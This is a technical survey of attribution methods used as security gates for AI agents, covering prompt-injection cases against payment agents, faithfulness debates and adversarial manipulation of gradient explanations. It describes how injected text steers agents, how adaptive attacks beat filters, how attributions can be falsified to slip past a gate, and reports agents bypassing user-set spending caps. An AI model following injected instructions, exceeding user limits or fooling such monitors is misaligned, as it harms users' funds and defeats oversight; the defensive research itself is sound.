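# Attribution Methods as Security Controls: How They Can Be Manipulated and What They Must Withstand

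## Attribution scores and the decisions that depend on them

In machine learning, attribution means dividing the credit for a single model output among the parts of the input. If a classifier labels a photograph "stop sign", an attribution method scores every pixel by its contribution to that label. If a language model answers a question from five documents, the method can score each document instead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, distinguishes attribution from explanation, which may also use examples or rules, and from interpretability, which is a property of a whole model.

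Researchers built attribution methods to explain models to people. Since 2025, several groups have also used attribution scores as a security control. They compute the scores while an AI agent (a language model connected to software that can act) is running, and use them to decide whether the agent may send a payment, read a file or post a message. Someone may therefore profit from making the scores wrong.

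### An invoice, three emails and a web page

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a contractor's invoice. The agent searches the inbox, reads three emails, opens a web page for the payment details, and proposes a transfer to an account the user has never paid before. The contractor may have changed banks, or someone may be stealing the money. The agent's input is made up of spans, which are blocks that each have one source. Here the spans are the request, the three emails and the web page. The purpose of attribution is to identify which span caused the proposal.

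The agent works in a loop. At each step, the language model receives the user's request and everything the agent has done and read so far, then produces the next action. That action may contain a tool call, which is a request to run a function with effects outside the model. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) represents a tool call as a function, such as "send money", paired with its arguments, such as an account number and an amount. Software around the model runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The loop repeats until the model makes no more tool calls.

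By the time the model chooses its action, the request, the emails and the web page form one sequence of text. Language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data, as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues noted in *AgentDojo* (2024). In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in content the model will read, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of the user while acting with the user's authority. Researchers call the attack indirect when the text arrives through an email or a web page, and *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) is an early account of indirect attacks.

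The invoice example is close to reported events. Trent (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* that on October 22, 2026, Sublime Security observed fraudulent invoices of around $88,000 that carried hidden instructions for email-reading agents. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments, and in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) covered phishing emails written for both human readers and AI assistants. Agents do have access to money, since banks have detected personal agents active inside customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Limits set by the user may not hold. Nine of ten frontier models bypassed user-set policies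 to lift spending caps in a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, described in PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

The example is hard because paying the invoice requires the send-money tool anyway. He and his colleagues distinguish attacks that need an extra tool (the user wanted a summary of some emails, and the agent sends money) from attacks that only change the arguments of a call the user wanted. They consider the second kind generally harder to stop, because taking tools away from the agent does not help. In the honest version of the story, the account number also comes from an email, so finding that an email influenced the transfer is not enough to show whether the number came from the contractor or the thief.

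### Four ways of finding the responsible span

Two of the four methods use numbers from inside the model, namely attention weights and gradients. A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in layers, each containing several attention heads. A head computes an attention weight for every token available to the one it is processing. The weights are positive and add up to one, and the head mixes information from those tokens in those proportions. A gradient is a derivative, the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. Training uses the gradient of the model's error with respect to its parameters, while attribution uses the gradient of an output with respect to the input or an intermediate value.

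An attention method adds up the attention weights on each span when the model begins to write its action. If the second email receives most of the weight and the user's request very little, the second email is the suspected cause of the action. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector based on this idea. The model computes these weights anyway, so obtaining them takes almost no extra computation. However, the defender must be able to read the model's internal state, which providers of closed commercial models do not allow.

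With a gradient method, the defender computes how strongly the probability of the proposed transfer responds to a small change at each token, then adds up the results by span. A gradient at one point describes only tiny changes, so refinements such as Integrated Gradients accumulate gradients along a path from a neutral reference input to the real one. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines attention and gradients. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the model's error with respect to that weight, which approximates how much hiding the token would change the error. Gradients require more access than attention does, since the defender needs the model's parameters and a backward pass through them. For a closed model, the defender usually computes the scores on a proxy, which is a smaller or open model. *RTBAS* used OPT-125m, a very small open model, to compute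 scores for actions that GPT-4o and Claude had chosen.

Deletion attribution, also called leave-one-out, removes a span and records how the probability of the action changes. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, define the score of a span X for an action Y, given the full context C, as

score of X = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

Suppose the model gives the suspicious transfer a probability of 0.60 with the full input. Removing the web page lowers the probability to 0.58, so the page scores 0.03. Removing the user's request lowers it to 0.30, for a score of 0.69, and removing the second email lowers it to 0.01, for a score of 4.1. The defender can compute these scores without access to the model's internals, but needs the probability of a chosen output on edited inputs and one further run for each span. Some commercial interfaces do not support such queries, so Kim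 and colleagues also use a proxy model. A defender who can see only the agent's finished actions can still edit the input, run the agent again, and check whether it makes the same call.

The remaining method is to ask a language model, called a judge. The judge receives the context and the proposed action, and answers in words which spans the action depended on or whether it serves the user's request. It needs only text access, so it works with any agent. However, its answer is an opinion about influence rather than a measurement. The judge may also read the injected text, a weakness that *SPILLWAY* (2026) points out in defences that have a model verify each action. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote fixed program checks to score the attacks in their benchmark because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language-model grader.

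The four methods might not identify the same email. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, because each requires a definition of what it means for part of the input to be absent, or a choice of what to compare the input with.

### Gates and their measures

A gate turns the score into a decision. It allows the transfer, blocks it, alters it (for instance by removing suspicious text and having the agent choose again) or escalates it to the user. A threshold usually separates these outcomes.

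Much of the work on agent gates reports results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments that includes a bank. Debenedetti and colleagues combined 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. In the bank, for example, one user task is to pay a bill, and one attacker's goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking.

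Attack success rate and benign utility each mean little without the other, because a gate that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a less extreme case, with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro and a text filter called PIGuard. Against a static attack, which is written without regard to the defence, the filter lowered the success rate from below 10% to 0.0%, but benign utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. An adaptive attack developed against PIGuard succeeded in 8.2% of all cases and 13.2% of the banking cases. Both rates are higher than the static attack's success rate without a filter.

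The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a gate flags, and it depends heavily on which harmless cases the gate receives. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran the same PIGuard filter on six collections of clean text, such as reading passages and exam questions. On average, the filter flagged 0.7% of the clean texts and missed 70% of the injected ones. A reader who saw only the 0.7% figure would not have predicted a loss of 35 points of utility in an agent's daily work.

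AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a working gate uses only one. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports results of both kinds for a detector that reads an agent's internal states, which is not an attribution method but is evaluated with the same measures. Its AUROC for telling injected tool calls from benign ones was 0.98 and 0.95 on two models. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 10% of benign calls, it caught 88% and 89% of the injected ones. If an agent made a thousand honest payments for every fraudulent one, a gate with those rates would hold up about a hundred honest payments for each fraudulent one and miss roughly one fraud in nine.

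### SentiNet, a gate for images

Gating on attribution is older than language-model agents. *SentiNet* (2018) protects image classifiers against malicious patches, such as a printed sticker that pushes the classifier toward a label the attacker chose. It relies on the fact that such a patch occupies one connected region and works in many different photographs.

It begins with a heat map from Grad-CAM, a gradient method for image networks. The later layers of such a network produce feature maps, coarse grids that record where in the picture some pattern occurs. For each feature map Aₖ, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the predicted label's score over the grid to get a weight wₖ, and then computes

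heat map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ)

High values in the heat map mark the places that raised the score for the label. SentiNet cuts out the region above a threshold and pastes it onto a collection of clean images. If the region contains a malicious patch, the classifier gives many of these images the attacker's label. A large innocent object can also change labels by covering what was underneath, so SentiNet repeats the pasting with a harmless pattern of the same shape. It flags the original image if the region's effect is unusual compared with the effects of regions from clean images.

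The heat map is used to select a region, and a separate experiment determines whether that region is dangerous. Separating these steps makes sense because the heat map for an unaltered photograph of a stop sign also highlights the sign most strongly. The evaluation covered patches, networks with tampered weights, networks trained on poisoned data, and patches designed to manipulate the heat map itself. These results are for image classifiers from 2018 to 2020 and are now dated. In most of the later gates for language models, the attribution score has a larger role in the decision.

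### What current systems do with the score

Attention Tracker uses attribution for detection, and rejects an input when too little attention falls on the user's instruction. CausalArmor uses it to decide which text to clean up. When a span's influence on a sensitive action rivals or exceeds that of the user's request, another model rewrites the span. AttriGuard reruns the agent on a version of the outside text with its commands weakened, and blocks any tool call that does not recur. The more recent *ActGuard* (2026) similarly masks one chunk of text at a time to find the external evidence that led to an unexpected choice of tool. RTBAS uses attribution to track untrusted data. It labels each span with how far the system trusts it and who may see it. A judge or an attention-based score then picks the spans the next action needs, and the user has to confirm any call that those spans' labels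 do not permit. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also infers which earlier inputs an action depended on, and checks those dependencies against a policy before the tool runs.

Zou and colleagues give attribution a later role, classifying attribution-based defences as forensic tools that trace the responsible text after another detector has raised an alarm.

### Three attackers

What an attacker can do to a score depends on what the attacker controls, and most of the literature concerns an attacker who controls text the agent reads. In the invoice example, this is the sender of an email or anyone able to edit the web page. He and colleagues assume that this attacker cannot change the user's request, the developer's standing instructions or the model's weights. Zhong and colleagues add that the attacker can use an application like any other customer, for example by writing the description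 on a small payment that the agent later reads. An attacker who can only write text may still know a lot about the defence. The adaptive attacker in *AttriGuard* knows it in full and sees how it responds, and the one in *PIShield* can study the detector's weights.

Other attackers control the model's weights or its training data. They could make the model misbehave on a secret cue, and perhaps keep its attributions looking normal when it does. SentiNet's tests included tampered and poisoned networks. Wang and colleagues assume a trusted model and also exclude compromised tools from their threat model.

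An attacker might also control the attribution software, which includes the code that divides the input into spans, the proxy model, the threshold, and the stored scores. This attacker can change the numbers directly instead of fooling the method. Ordinary software security has to deal with this, because no property of an attribution method can. Using proxies increases the risk, because someone who tampers with a downloaded proxy model controls the score without touching the agent.

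### The argument for gating on attribution

The case for these gates starts from the weakness of text filters. He and colleagues found that many defences stop the well-known injection phrases almost completely but give little protection against text that reads like part of an office routine. An attacker can always reword the injected text, but it must still influence the action for the attack to succeed. He and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, build on the contrast between legitimate use, where the user's request is the main cause of a sensitive action, and an attack, where an untrusted span of text is the main cause. A gate that measures causes should therefore be able to stop the action without recognising the wording, though this conclusion depends on four premises.

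1. The score reports real influence. If it names the second email, then the second email did move the model toward the transfer.

2. The score keeps doing so under attack, including when the author of the email knows the method and writes with it in mind.

3. Influence tells harmful actions from harmless ones. The contractor's genuine email also supplies an account number, and *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) takes up exactly the case in which a causal signal makes legitimate tool use look like an attack. The trouble grows with the amount the user leaves open. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, with the model Gemini-2.5-Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases where the request left most to the agent and in 13.9% where it specified everything. He and colleagues exclude the extreme case from their defence altogether, in which the user tells the agent to do whatever some document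 says and the attacker can edit the document.

4. The gate causes no harm when the score is wrong. An error could hold up a payment that was due, or delete the correct account number from a genuine invoice. It could also let a theft through and leave a log that credits the user's own request.

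## Faithfulness: whether an attribution reports real influence

In the invoice example, deletion attribution gave the second email a score of 4.1 and the web page a score of 0.03. It is difficult to check whether such scores reflect real influence, even without an attacker, because we have no independent record of why a neural network produced an output. Different methods also give different results. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods put the inputs in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

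### Faithful and plausible attributions

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that researchers had often confused. An attribution is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. A second model trained on human explanations can write a plausible account of what the first model did, but nothing guarantees that the account is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a court that is shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the court will act on it.

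People cannot tell by looking at an attribution whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the attribution. If a log attributes a suspicious transfer to a suspicious-looking email, a reviewer will probably accept that explanation, even if the model took the account number from a web page.

Usefulness does not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users decide which answers to trust, but they have nothing to do with how the model works. Similarly, a gate could stop attacks without measuring influence if its score happened to be high during them. It would fail once an attacker found a way to keep the score low.

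Since nobody can observe faithfulness directly, researchers test for things that ought to follow from it. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently.

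None of these assumptions is safe. In the invoice example, the parts do not contribute independently if the user's request and the email produce the transfer only in combination. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the assumptions, and they expect every method to eventually fail a strict test, because an attribution simplifies the model and so loses information. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. This approach suits a gate, whose operator needs to know how often the scores are wrong for payments but does not need a guarantee for every possible text.

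### Substitutes for the true influence

A deletion test removes the parts of the input that an attribution ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. It can also remove the lowest-ranked parts and check that the output stays the same. The main weakness is that the edited input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) illustrates this with a classifier that tells cows from camels. The sky should be irrelevant, but painting it a uniform colour creates an unnatural picture, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. A tester would then wrongly conclude that the sky had mattered.

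One remedy is to delete the parts ranked as important from every training image and train a new model on what remains. Bhalla and colleagues cite a study that did this and found most gradient-based methods no better than a random ranking. The new model is accustomed to blanked-out images, but it is not the model whose decision needed explaining. Deletion tests are also a poor check on attribution methods that work by deletion, because both perform the same operation and will share its errors.

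Experimenters can also build inputs in which only a known part is informative, and check whether the attribution finds that part. However, the model may have learned to rely on something else. Bhalla and colleagues prove that their attribution recovers the informative part, but the proof assumes that the classifier is the best possible one and tolerates blanking of the uninformative parts. With an ordinary classifier, an attribution that highlights the background could be wrong, or it could correctly show that the classifier relies on the background.

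Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed its heat maps. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned, so a faithful heat map should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, the method SentiNet relies on, did change. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map for a random network as for a trained one.

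In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Integrated Gradients maps from these networks still showed the outline of the object, although the signs of many scores had changed. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one. They also ran an edge detector, which uses no trained model, and its output closely resembled some of the heat maps.

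Passing these checks shows that a method depends on the model in some way, but not that it measures influence correctly. Failing them is also less conclusive than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task and the data. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label.

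All these image results predate current models, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

### The dispute over attention

The best-known argument about faithfulness began in 2019 and concerned attention in small networks that transformers have since replaced. A typical one read a text word by word in both directions and stored a vector for each word. A single attention layer then computed a weighted average of the vectors, and the network made its prediction from that average. Researchers often presented the weights as showing which words had mattered.

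Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explained a model's predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. They found only weak agreement. On film reviews from IMDb, the average rank correlation was 0.37 between attention and gradients, and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better. Jain and Wallace consider attention's disagreement with these measures a reason for caution, though they do not treat either measure as the truth.

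To test whether different weights give different predictions, they kept the trained network fixed and changed only its attention weights. Shuffling the weights among the words often made little difference. They then searched for weights α′ that were as far as possible from the original weights α but left the prediction ŷ almost unchanged:

maximise JSD(α′, α) subject to TVD(ŷ(α′), ŷ(α)) ≤ 0.01

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two sets of weights on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. The total variation distance (TVD) measures the difference between two predictions on a scale from 0 to 1. For many texts, the search found weights very different from the originals. In one negative film review, the original weights favoured the word "waste" and the alternative weights favoured "was", yet the network's score was 0.01 (strongly negative) with both. Jain and Wallace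 argued that the two words could not both be responsible. Attention was a better guide to influence when the network was used to detect diabetes from hospital notes. Moving attention away from a few words changed the prediction, probably because those words are decisive in such cases.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran a test more relevant to a gate by checking whether the decision changes when the parts with high attention weights are removed. Their networks sorted reviews and questions into five or ten categories. In one experiment they set the weight of the top-ranked sentence to zero, rescaled the other weights, and compared the effect with that of removing a random sentence. Removing only the top-ranked sentence changed the decision in 8% to 12% of documents, depending on the dataset, while removing only the random one changed it in 1% to 3%. Attention was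 therefore better than chance at finding a sentence that affected the decision, but in at least 84% of documents neither removal changed it.

They then removed items in order of attention until the decision changed, and did the same in order of gradient. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. For ten of the 16 networks whose word vectors included information from neighbouring words, the gradient order took fewer removals than the attention order in more than half of the texts. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention often did slightly better than gradient alone, which gives some support to the similar product that RTBAS uses.

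Both studies point to the same cause, which is that the network mixes information between words before it computes attention. The vector stored at one word may then contain information from many others, so a high weight on that position does not mean that the word itself mattered. When Jain and Wallace used a network that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on IMDb rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. When Serrano and Smith removed the mixing step from their networks, attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better.

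Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters trained jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each text, and had not shown that any trained network would produce them. The average IMDb review also has 179 words, and many different sets of 179 weights can produce the same weighted average. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention can provide an explanation even if others exist.

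They also tested whether the networks needed attention at all. On two news datasets, fixing all the weights to be equal cost less than one point of F1, a measure of accuracy that takes both missed cases and false alarms into account. They concluded that these datasets could not settle the question. On others, they trained a complete second network to copy the first one's predictions while using different attention. For each text it minimised

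TVD(predictions) − λ · KL(attention weights)

where KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and λ sets how much that difference counts. This worked. On IMDb, the second network's predictions differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, its F1 was just as high, and its attention differed by 0.405 on the JSD scale.

To find out whether the new weights were as informative as the old ones, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation and had to average the words with the weights supplied. The F1 scores were:

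| Dataset | Equal weights | Original attention | Adversarial attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Movie sentences (SST) | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On three of the four datasets, the original weights were much better guides, so they contained real information about which words mattered for the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter still concluded that the adversarial networks should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the only true explanation.

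Later papers disagreed about how easy it is to find alternative attention weights. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argued that training the second network to copy the original's predictions, including its mistakes, pushes it toward similar attention, which makes alternatives look rarer than they are. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training on question answering and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and did not get different attention weights.

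For a gate, the removal tests matter more than the alternative weights, because a high score has to mean that the action would change without the span. The score does not have to give the only possible explanation of a transfer. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply does not establish that high attention meets this requirement, and Serrano and Smith found that it often fails to. Serrano and Smith's finding that attention is a noisy indicator of importance therefore still holds, but Jain and Wallace's claim that alternative weights refute an explanation does not, at least where the operator trusts the model. (A model deliberately trained to give deceptive attention is a different problem.) Nobody in this debate tested a modern transformer, but transformers mix information between tokens in every layer, so the cause that both removal and correlation studies identified is still present. Attention Tracker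 requires only that attention to the user's instruction usually falls during an attack, which is a weaker condition than faithfulness.

### What complete and linear methods cannot decide

Some attribution methods come with mathematical guarantees. Integrated Gradients is one, and another is SHAP, which scores a feature by its average effect when added to different combinations of the other features. Both are complete, which means that the scores φ of the p features add up to the difference between the output for the input x and the average output for a baseline, such as a blank input or a sample of training data:

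φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Both are also linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, later published in PNAS, that these guarantees do not establish how the output would change if a feature changed slightly, which people often use the methods to find out. For a model f with one input, a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). Suppose one model rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, and keeps rising. Another also starts at 0, climbs to 2 halfway, and has fallen to 1 at the actual input, where it is still falling. Both get a score of 1, but increasing the input slightly raises the first model's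 output and lowers the second's.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. It concerns any test that looks only at a complete and linear attribution and tries to decide between two behaviours of the model near x, such as rising and falling. The test's sensitivity is its chance of recognising one behaviour, and its specificity is its chance of recognising the other, each taken for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

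specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss that doesn't use the model already achieves equality. The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously, although the result also extends to features with more than a few distinct values. It also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small neighbourhood of x, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near x with simple piecewise-linear shapes elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks meet this last condition.

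The theorem concerns the least favourable models, so ordinary trained networks could be easier to explain. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They checked whether two things could be inferred from the attributions: which way to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

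Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as a limit on all feature-attribution methods, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved it only for methods that are complete and linear, and only for questions about small changes to the input. The theorem covers Integrated Gradients on a language model because the model represents each token as a list of continuous numbers. It does not directly cover SHAP scores for whole spans if each span can only be present or absent, because it requires features that can take more than two values.

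Bilodeau and colleagues also show how a narrower question can escape the theorem. A plain gradient correctly answers a question about a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, the user can run the model on many altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes more than L times as fast as the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of more than ε in the output when the feature moves by up to δ. With n random trials, a simple test never raises a false alarm and has

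sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity of just over 90% takes about 20,000 trials.

A payment gate most needs to test whether the agent would still propose this transfer if the second email were missing. Deletion attribution tests this directly. It does not guarantee completeness, so the scores in the invoice example have no meaningful sum. The result is correct for the edit the defender made, but it is not a general measure of responsibility. It can miss an email when another span would have been enough to cause the same transfer.

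A proxy model weakens even this narrow answer, because the defender then measures how the proxy would have reacted rather than the agent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a reason to expect the two to differ. It presents a computer-checked proof that no complete ranking of strongly correlated features can be both faithful and stable when equally good models rely on different features. Two emails that repeat the same payment details are correlated in roughly this sense, so the agent might depend on one and the proxy on the other, even if both propose the same transfer.

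### Tests on language models

Newer tests apply these ideas to language models. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a needle-in-a-haystack test. They hid a sentence containing an invented password in a long irrelevant text, asked the model for the password at the end, and confirmed that it answered correctly. Only the developer's instructions, the password sentence and the question should have affected the answer. The hit ratio is the share of the total attribution score that falls on those three parts.

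The researchers tested seven methods on the open model Llama-2-7B, including methods based on gradients, attention and Shapley values. Even with short texts, more than half of the score fell on irrelevant tokens. Results worsened sharply beyond about 1,000 tokens, and beyond 2,000 several methods were close to a baseline that scores every token equally. With prompts of 10,000 tokens, the share on irrelevant tokens could exceed 90%. Much of this misplaced score fell on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

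The hit ratio understates how well some of these methods would work in other uses. Suppose each of 20 tokens in the password sentence receives 1% of the total score and each of 2,000 irrelevant tokens receives 0.04%. The hit ratio is only 20%, even though each important token scores 25 times as high as an irrelevant one. A person looking at the highlighted text would find the password at once, but a gate that adds up scores by span would rank the irrelevant text higher, because its total is four times that of the password sentence. Agent inputs are often like this, with a short instruction or account number among pages of harmless material. Averaging the scores within each span would help in this example, but it would dilute the score of an injected sentence inside a long email.

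The test also assumes that irrelevant text has no influence, which is plausible for copying a password but may not be exactly true. The results come from Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, and the seven methods score individual tokens, so the results do not show how well deleting whole spans would work on a current agent.

Zhang and colleagues propose a method called Attention Bias Optimization. It adds an adjustable number to the model's raw attention score for each token, then searches for the smallest adjustments that make the output more probable, and uses these as the attribution. In their tests it was 10% to 30% more accurate than existing methods. The idea came from an experiment with a text that contained three contradictory passwords. The model preferred the first, but as the researchers increased attention to the second, its probability rose from about 14% to about 40% and it became the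 model's answer. Attention in a transformer can therefore change what the model does, which the shuffling experiments of 2019 might have put in doubt. The experiment doesn't establish that the weights the model computes by itself show which tokens had the most influence.

A small case study by Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, illustrates the difference. They studied language models that grade students' answers, where a student might add text telling the grader to award full marks. One defence is to add an instruction warning the grader. On the open model Qwen3-4B, they compared three such instructions and measured the attention each received, averaged over all layers and heads, and how far each reduced attention to the student's injected text.

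An instruction placed before the answer, telling the model to treat what followed as data, received 0.0733 of the attention and cut attention to the injected text by 54.5%. A final reminder about grading, placed after the answer, received more attention, about 0.090, but cut attention to the injected text by only about 32%. A warning to check for manipulation, also placed after the answer, received 0.0712 and cut it by about 28%. Li and colleagues think position and wording explain the difference. The model processes text in order, so an early instruction can affect how it represents the injected text, while a later one can only affect what the model does afterwards.

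Of the three instructions, the final reminder received the most attention, but the boundary placed before the answer did more to reduce attention to the injected text. A gate that ranked the instructions by attention would therefore have placed the reminder above the boundary. The comparison covers only one small model and measures effect as a change in attention, so it does not show which instruction best protected the grades.

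## Adversarial attacks on gradient and surrogate explanations

The second premise of the argument for gating is that an attribution still reflects real influence when someone is trying to falsify it. Researchers began testing this on image classifiers in 2017. The networks they tested are now dated, but the mathematical reasons the attacks work do not depend on a network's age.

### Two kinds of manipulation

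Let f(x) be a model's output for the input x, and h(x) the attribution of that output. An attacker replaces x with a slightly different input x′. In manipulation A, the attribution changes while the output stays the same:

f(x′) ≈ f(x), but h(x′) is far from h(x)

In manipulation B, the output changes to one the attacker wants, while the attribution still looks harmless:

f(x′) = the attacker's output, but h(x′) ≈ a harmless attribution

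For images, "slightly different" usually means that no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε, so that people do not notice.

Suppose a gate stops a transfer whenever attribution scores show that an email influenced it more than the user's request did. Under manipulation B, the thief's email makes the agent pay the thief, but the scores attribute the payment mainly to the user's request, so the gate allows it. Under manipulation A, the agent proposes the same payment to the contractor as it would have without the manipulation, but the scores attribute it mainly to an email. The gate then blocks a legitimate payment or asks the user to confirm it. Someone could exploit these false alarms, for example to delay payments or to get users into the habit of approving everything, but A alone does not redirect any money.

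An experiment that achieves A therefore does not show that the same attribution method fails against B. In principle, an attacker could achieve B by finding an input that causes the theft and then shifting the blame without stopping the theft. However, one small change to the input would have to produce both effects, and some methods tie the scores to the output, so a large change in one forces a change in the other. General statements about manipulated explanations often concern only A. For example, Sarpong and Commey are describing A when they call it well documented that attackers can produce arbitrary attribution maps with negligible changes to the prediction.

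Whether an attribution passes as harmless depends on who checks it. In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) examine cases in which a person sees the explanation as well as the output. They argue that the attacker must consider the type of problem, the purpose of the explanation and the reviewer's expertise. They also point out that explanations make a new deception possible, since an attacker can use one to persuade an expert that a wrong classification is right. A payment gate is easier to satisfy in one respect, because it compares a few numbers with a threshold and does not require a believable story.

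### Why an attribution can change while the output stays

A function of two features shows how manipulation A is possible:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(100x₂)

The second term is never larger than 0.01, so x₂ has almost no influence on the output. Its gradient, however, is cos(100x₂), which is as large as the gradient for x₁ when x₂ = 0. A small change to x₂ then has a large effect on the gradient:

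| x₂ | Change in the output | Gradient for x₁ | Gradient for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0157 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.0314 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A gradient method scores the two features equally at x₂ = 0 but gives x₂ a score of zero at x₂ = 0.0157. At x₂ = 0.0314, the output is the same as at x₂ = 0, but the gradient for x₂ has the opposite sign.

The cause is a ripple that is low but steep. A ripple of height a and frequency ω moves the output by at most a, but its slope can reach aω, and the rate at which its slope changes can reach aω². In the example these three numbers are 0.01, 1 and 100. The rate of change of the slope is the second derivative, and it measures how sharply the function curves. For a model with many features, the second derivatives form a table called the Hessian, H, and a small change δ to the input changes the gradient by about

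gradient at (x + δ) − gradient at x ≈ Hδ

The Hessian of a linear model is zero everywhere, so no change to the input can alter the gradient, as Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021) note in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*. Deep networks are far from linear and lack this guarantee.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) demonstrated manipulation A on 512 photographs that an ImageNet classifier had labelled correctly. They searched for the change to each photograph that would disturb its attribution most without changing the label or altering any pixel value by more than a fixed limit. They tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit back through the network by comparing its activity on the input with its activity on a reference input. Every photograph kept its label, and the classifier's confidence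 hardly changed. In one picture of a trailer truck, the attribution moved from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

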